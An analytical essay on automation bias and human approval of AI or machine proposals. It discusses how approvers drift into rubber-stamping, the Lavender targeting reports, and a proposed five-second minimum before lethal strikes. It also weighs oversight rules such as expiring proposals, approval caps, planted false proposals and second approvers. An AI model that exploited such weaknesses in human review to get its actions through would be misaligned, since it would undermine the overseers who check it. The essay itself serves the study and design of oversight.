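Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The aircraft and robot experiments could detect only errors of commission. But a security analyst who spends the day answering approval requests may also stop looking for intruders that the software has not detected.

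These experiments also asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. With a staged action, the approver usually sees the machine's proposal first. The approver can then look for something wrong with it, which takes less effort than working out an answer but tends to keep attention on whatever the proposal mentions. The pilots who looked only for the changes they expected had the same problem.

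Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Something similar seems to happen with automated advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Better software can therefore make the approver a weaker safeguard while still making the whole system safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad proposals fall from ten in 100 to one in 100, and that the approver's miss rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent. The number of bad actions that go ahead falls from four to 0.8 per 100 proposals, but the number the approver stops also falls, from six to 0.2. An organisation that relies on human review for its safety would then be getting very little protection from it.

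Time pressure also reduces checking, as it did among the pilots. Participants in the survey by Horowitz and Kahn changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter times and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

### When a check is worth its cost

An approver who stops checking may be making a sensible decision, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model. Even without a queue, checking a proposal pays only if

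p × c × H > K

where p is the chance that the proposal is bad, c is the chance that a check would catch the problem, H is the harm if it gets through, and K is the cost of the check. Here are two cases with invented numbers, where a minute of the approver's time costs one dollar.

| | Renaming a test file | Changing a live customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal is bad (p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
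| Chance that a check catches it (c) | 80% | 80% |
| Harm if it gets through (H) | $2 | $5 million |
| Average harm a check prevents | 1.6 cents | $400 |
| Cost of the check (K) | 50 cents | $10 |
| Checking pays if p is above | 31% | 1 in 400,000 |

Checking 10,000 file names would cost $5,000 and prevent $160 of harm, so an approver is right to click through them. The same habit would be a mistake with the database, where skipping the check saves $10 but costs $400 on average, even though nothing goes wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000.

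That record of success also makes the mistake hard to notice. Suppose both kinds of request use the same button and one in 1,000 concerns the database. An approver who answers 100 requests a day would have about a one-in-ten chance of receiving a bad database change in a 40-year career. A company with 1,000 such approvers would receive two or three a year. Nearly every approver could truthfully report that skipping checks had never caused serious harm.

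A long run of good proposals is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the statisticians' rule of three, after n proposals without a bad one, the true rate of bad ones could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. It would take 1.2 million faultless database changes to show that the rate was below 1 in 400,000. A thousand good proposals in a row therefore don't justify skipping the check on a grave action.

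*The Development of Overtrust* presented this choice as a story. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a cat with a feeding robot. They could call to make sure the cat had been fed, but would then miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings. The study treats skipping the call as overtrust, but by the formula, that depends on how much harm a missed feeding would do. Missing the trip would hardly be justified to prevent one late meal, but it would be if there were a real risk of the cat starving.

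The calculation changes if someone else bears the harm. If the approver of the database change expects at worst a reprimand, and would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the check is worth only eight cents to the approver. It still takes $10 worth of effort. An approver who would lose nothing by being careless, or who has to meet a quota, may neglect checks that the organisation badly needs.

The value of c also matters. If the screen leaves out the fact that makes a proposal bad, c is close to zero, and even a careful check of a serious action wastes time.

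### When people do better with a machine

Machine proposals can also improve people's work. In the experiment by Ruff and colleagues, approving a machine's proposals worked better than manual control. In the reasoning problems of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people with AI help did far better than people working alone when the AI was right, and only somewhat worse when it was wrong. If those rates held generally, the help would be worth having as long as the AI was right more than about one time in eight.

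These results differ from the robot experiments mainly in the quality of the advice. The table assumes a two-way choice in which people are right 72 percent of the time alone, like the laboratory participants, and follow 60 percent of the advice that contradicts their own choice, whether it is good or bad. It also assumes that the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

| | Random advice | Advice that is right 97% of the time |
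|---|---|---|
| Person right, machine wrong | 36% of cases | 2% of cases |
| Person wrong, machine right | 14% of cases | 27% of cases |
| Accuracy after advice | 59% | 87% |

The person behaves the same way in both columns but loses 13 points with one machine and gains 15 with the other. A study that compares people with and without a good machine will therefore find a benefit even if those people can't tell good advice from bad. Only a test that includes bad proposals, like the one Anthropic gave its 1,053 testers, can show whether people catch the machine's mistakes.

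The kind of mistake the machine makes also matters. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm system may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. Designers often make alarms sensitive because a missed danger seems worse than a false alarm, but people learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

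Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system, and a practice of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error in 1988, when the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

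In the last column of the table, the person reaches 87 percent with a machine that would have reached 97 percent alone. If every mistake does equal harm, this person would have to reject the machine's wrong advice almost 13 times as readily as its right advice to improve on the machine. The requirement is lower for a strike that could be postponed with little harm but would kill civilians if the target were wrong.

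## A proposed five-second minimum and other rules for release

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a legal limit on how fast a person can release a lethal strike. At least five seconds would have to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would not cover defensive systems that cannot wait, such as those that shoot down rockets in flight.

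### The gap in Directive 3000.09

US weapons policy sets no minimum time for a decision. Its main text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that an officer could meet this requirement by merely scanning a recommendation before authorizing it.

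The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the 2012 version. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a crew facing an incoming missile cannot deliberate like a staff planning to bomb a building, but a flexible standard can still have a minimum.

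The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends targets to human staff. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that definitions centred on the weapon fit poorly when AI helps choose the target before anyone aims.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed update could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

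In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of how targets were selected. The article lists no minimum time among the requirements, so the bill apparently omits the proposed five-second minimum.

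O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. They probably overstate the bill's effect when they write that it would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. The directive already permits weapons that select and attack targets on their own, usually after a review by senior officials, and the same phrase in a statute would not by itself require a person to approve each strike. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add safeguards to the bill.

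### What an approver can do in five seconds

ARI bases the five-second minimum mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. In less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds and then levels off. ARI also cites research on combat identification, in which position reports that arrived about ten seconds late made people noticeably worse at identifying forces. ARI treats ten seconds as the point where waiting does real harm.

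Neither comparison closely matches the approver's task. A driver has to take in a scene, whereas an approver has to decide whether to believe a claim about a target. Late position reports do harm because they are out of date, and software could avoid that by updating the positions while the approver thinks. The driving studies alone would support a seven-second minimum better than a five-second one.

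In ARI's own example, a naval officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 percent. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat comes from it, or whether the software's training data included boats of this type. Five seconds would not be enough to answer either question. ARI addresses the second question separately by proposing that suppliers document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract.

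The proposal doesn't specify what happens if the officer does nothing. ARI wants systems that wait for approval to become the norm, which would make each attack a staged action. But a carelessly written law could permit a veto window, because a weapon that fired after five seconds unless somebody stopped it would also leave five seconds between recommendation and attack. The law would also have to measure the five seconds from the recommendation to the release, not to the attack. Otherwise, a commander could approve a strike instantly and still comply if the aircraft needed an hour to reach the target.

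Even a well-written five-second minimum would rarely slow anyone down. One approver could still make 720 decisions an hour, so two could exceed the army's goal of 1,000. In the 2026 experiments with AI agents, people who saw ordinary prompts typically took 8 to 16 seconds and still approved about half of the bad requests.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, suggest that the same problem arises when the action is a bombing. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name.

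One source told Abraham that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The source said the human was often no more than a "rubber stamp". According to Common Dreams, another source described verifying a target for "just a few seconds".

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Conversation quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

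A legal analysis, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Officers may have had a duty to examine each target but neglected it under pressure. The accounts conflict, however, on whether the army required a thorough check in the first weeks. The evidence against the military also comes from anonymous sources. Records of what officers looked at, and for how long, could settle the matter.

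If the sources are right, a five-second law would have changed nothing, because officers were already taking four times as long. The problem was the check itself, which only established whether the name belonged to a man. The column in The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the system's reported error rate as 10 percent, which would mean 100 wrong names in every 1,000. Assume, for illustration, that 90 of those 100 are men. An officer who performs the check perfectly will refuse ten of the wrong names and approve the other 90. Checking all 1,000 names takes more than five and a half hours and still comes close to rubber-stamping, however conscientious the officer is.

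More time could still have helped, since nobody can examine the intelligence on a person in 20 seconds. ARI itself calls time a "necessary but insufficient condition" for oversight. But a law that sets only a minimum time allows an organisation to comply by using a check that cannot catch most of the errors.

### Proposals that expire

An expiry rule cancels a staged action after a set time unless a person or a machine has checked the facts again. Security tools already use time-outs on approval requests, and the Department of Defense has a similar rule for weapons. If a system cannot complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must stop or get new input from the operator.

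Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still applies to each tank the drones might find.

If the tanks can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is about three square kilometres. Because the area grows with the square of the time, a shorter expiry greatly reduces the chance that the drones will attack something else by mistake.

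How long the check takes depends on who does it. Software can repeat a sensor reading in seconds, but a person may need several minutes to compare images. The check also has to use fresh evidence, as the Minab strike showed. If the time limit is too short, the approver may see the same proposal so often that they stop reading it. For example, a proposal that waits an hour and expires every ten minutes will come back repeatedly.

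The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues did not include an expiry rule, so they do not show how many bad actions such a rule would stop. The argument for expiry is strongest where the facts change quickly and a machine can recheck them.

### Limits on approvals per hour

A cap on approvals prevents an organisation from handling a large number of proposals by hurrying the approver. If a proper review takes three minutes, the cap would be 20 an hour, and any further proposals would have to wait or go to somebody else, which means either delays or a larger staff.

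The evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when they make fewer of them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but Yan's participants did no better when they had fewer actions to review. Neither study tested an hourly cap, so there is little basis for choosing a particular limit.

A cap is also easy to get around. If a commander can approve 40 strikes with one click, the cap has to apply to each strike rather than each click. Managers could also stay under the cap by pre-authorizing more actions, which may be sensible for blocking a website nobody has visited but would defeat the cap's purpose for air strikes.

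### Planted false proposals

An organisation can mix proposals it knows are bad into the approver's ordinary work and count how many the approver refuses. Airports similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The planted proposals must be unable to cause harm if the approver releases them, like the swapped prompts in Anthropic's study.

If two in every 100 proposals are planted, they add about 2 percent to the approver's work. Measuring one person's catch rate takes time, however. An approver who catches eight of the first ten planted proposals could have a true catch rate from about 44 to 97 percent. After 80 catches in 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. Someone who reviews 20 proposals an hour would need about 31 eight-hour shifts to see 100 planted ones. An employer could get an estimate sooner by combining the results of a whole team.

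Planting bad proposals may also keep people alert. If one real proposal in 1,000 is bad, adding the planted ones means the approver sees a bad proposal about once in 50. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare things in pictures more often than common ones, so this should help. Anthropic's study measured how many dangerous commands people caught, but not whether repeated tests with feedback would have made them catch more.

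The method suits some settings much better than others. A programmer who refuses a planted command loses a few seconds. But officers might mistake a planted missile warning for a real attack, as they did in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display, or they might dismiss a real warning as a test. Either mistake could be disastrous, so nuclear commanders should confine such tests to separate exercises.

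### A second independent approver

Requiring two people to approve a proposal can stop far more bad ones, but only if they make different mistakes. Approver B from the earlier example releases 45 percent of bad proposals and refuses 5 percent of good ones. Two such approvers whose mistakes were unrelated would release only about 20 percent of bad proposals, but would refuse nearly 10 percent of good ones. Two approvers as lax as Anthropic's testers, who each released 86 percent of dangerous commands, would still release about 75 percent.

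In practice, people's mistakes tend to overlap. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused an even smaller share of the dangerous commands that the automatic checker missed than of those it caught. The mistakes of two people looking at the same screen might overlap even more, particularly if the second can see that the first has approved.

The second approver should therefore answer separately and, where possible, use different evidence. The reviewers of the Minab target may not have done this. If both people work at the same time, the decision takes only as long as the slower review, but the organisation pays for twice the review time. If they work in turn, the decision time roughly doubles. Anthropic's study did not test two human approvers, so it cannot show how much a second person would add.

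### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Another rule would show the approver the evidence and ask for a judgement before revealing the machine's recommendation. For an air strike, an analyst might have to describe a building from a recent image before seeing the label "naval facility". This prevents the machine's answer from directing the analyst's attention and records when the analyst changed their mind.

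Requiring an independent judgement probably adds the most time of these rules, because the approver has to repeat some of the work that staging saves. In the earlier timing example, a judgement that took ten minutes instead of three would reduce the saving from 17.5 minutes to 10.5.

People can still follow bad advice after making an initial judgement. Participants in the robot experiments by Holbrook and colleagues answered first but still deferred to the robot in most disagreements. In the data from Berger and colleagues, people mostly kept their first judgement, even when the advice was right.

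These studies cannot show whether it helps for analysts to make their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer, because they include no comparison with people who see the machine's answer first. The first judgement can also easily become a formality. An analyst who learns that a wrong answer has no consequences, and that the machine will supply a better one in a moment, can save effort by guessing quickly.

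### Extra steps for irreversible actions

Designers can make a dangerous action harder to release than a harmless one, for example by requiring the approver to type the target's name, give a reason or look at a preview of the effects. If one action in 100 is irreversible, spending two extra minutes on that action alone adds two minutes per 100 actions, compared with 28 minutes for spending an extra 17 seconds on every action.

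In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took 17 seconds longer with the fullest prompt, which more than halved approvals of bad requests. That was the best result for any of these rules in the 2026 experiments. The prompt worked by giving people evidence they had lacked, but the experiment did not test an obstacle that provides no evidence, such as typing a word or waiting for a countdown. People who do that a hundred times a day will probably learn to do it without thinking.

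A badly designed extra step can cause an accident. After a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. A tactical director later ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. ARI recounts that the order automatically started an attack, and a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft for the second time. The director either did not know the order would do this or forgot under pressure.

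Preparing a weapon and releasing it therefore need separate orders, and the approver must be able to tell the two orders apart. Directive 3000.09 now requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable, for instance by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

### The cost of waiting

Every added second can let a target escape or an attacker strike first. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in five seconds, enough to turn a corner or drive into a crowd. ARI acknowledges that if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second minimum would put US forces at a disadvantage. It replies that commanders already put up with delays from slow communications, and that some fast air-defence systems leave supervisors a few seconds to step in.

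ARI's exclusions cover the most urgent cases. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles, have to react in milliseconds, so a five-second wait would make them useless. They also target projectiles rather than people. But ARI would also exclude other systems that intercept incoming weapons. If a Patriot's computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, the crew would believe they were intercepting an incoming weapon. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI cites this accident in support of the minimum, but the minimum might not have applied to it.

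Waivers could weaken the rule further. At the start of a war, when proposals are most numerous and review is most likely to suffer, a commander under pressure might waive the minimum for the whole campaign. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting each waiver to one mission and a few hours.

For planned strikes, the time that staging has already saved is a good answer to the objection. In the DASH trials, software recommended a weapon in seconds, while a battle manager without it took about ten minutes. A commander could spend five minutes on the decision and still finish in little more than half the old time.

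Even in a very large campaign, careful review would need fewer people than one might expect. The next table shows the work needed to approve 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as the United States struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

| Time for each target | Total review time | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
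| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 32 |

Filling thirty-two shifts would take few people compared with the more than 2,000 who staffed the 2003 targeting cell in Iraq. It would be harder to find enough people with both the rank to authorize a strike and the knowledge to judge it. Delegating the decision to junior officers would solve the problem of rank, but they might be less able to judge the strike.

The saved minutes also have to be available for the decision. Staging cannot give a ship's crew more time than an incoming missile allows. In other cases, a military may already have used the savings for something else, such as a smaller staff or more targets per day. The approver may get none of the saved time unless a rule or a commander reserves some for the decision.

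ARI would let commanders and the armed services require more than five seconds where an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the type of target is easily confused with something else. An officer facing a boat racing towards a ship might then have to wait only the minimum five seconds. A strike on a building that has been on a target list for years could wait 15 minutes while somebody looked at a recent photograph.
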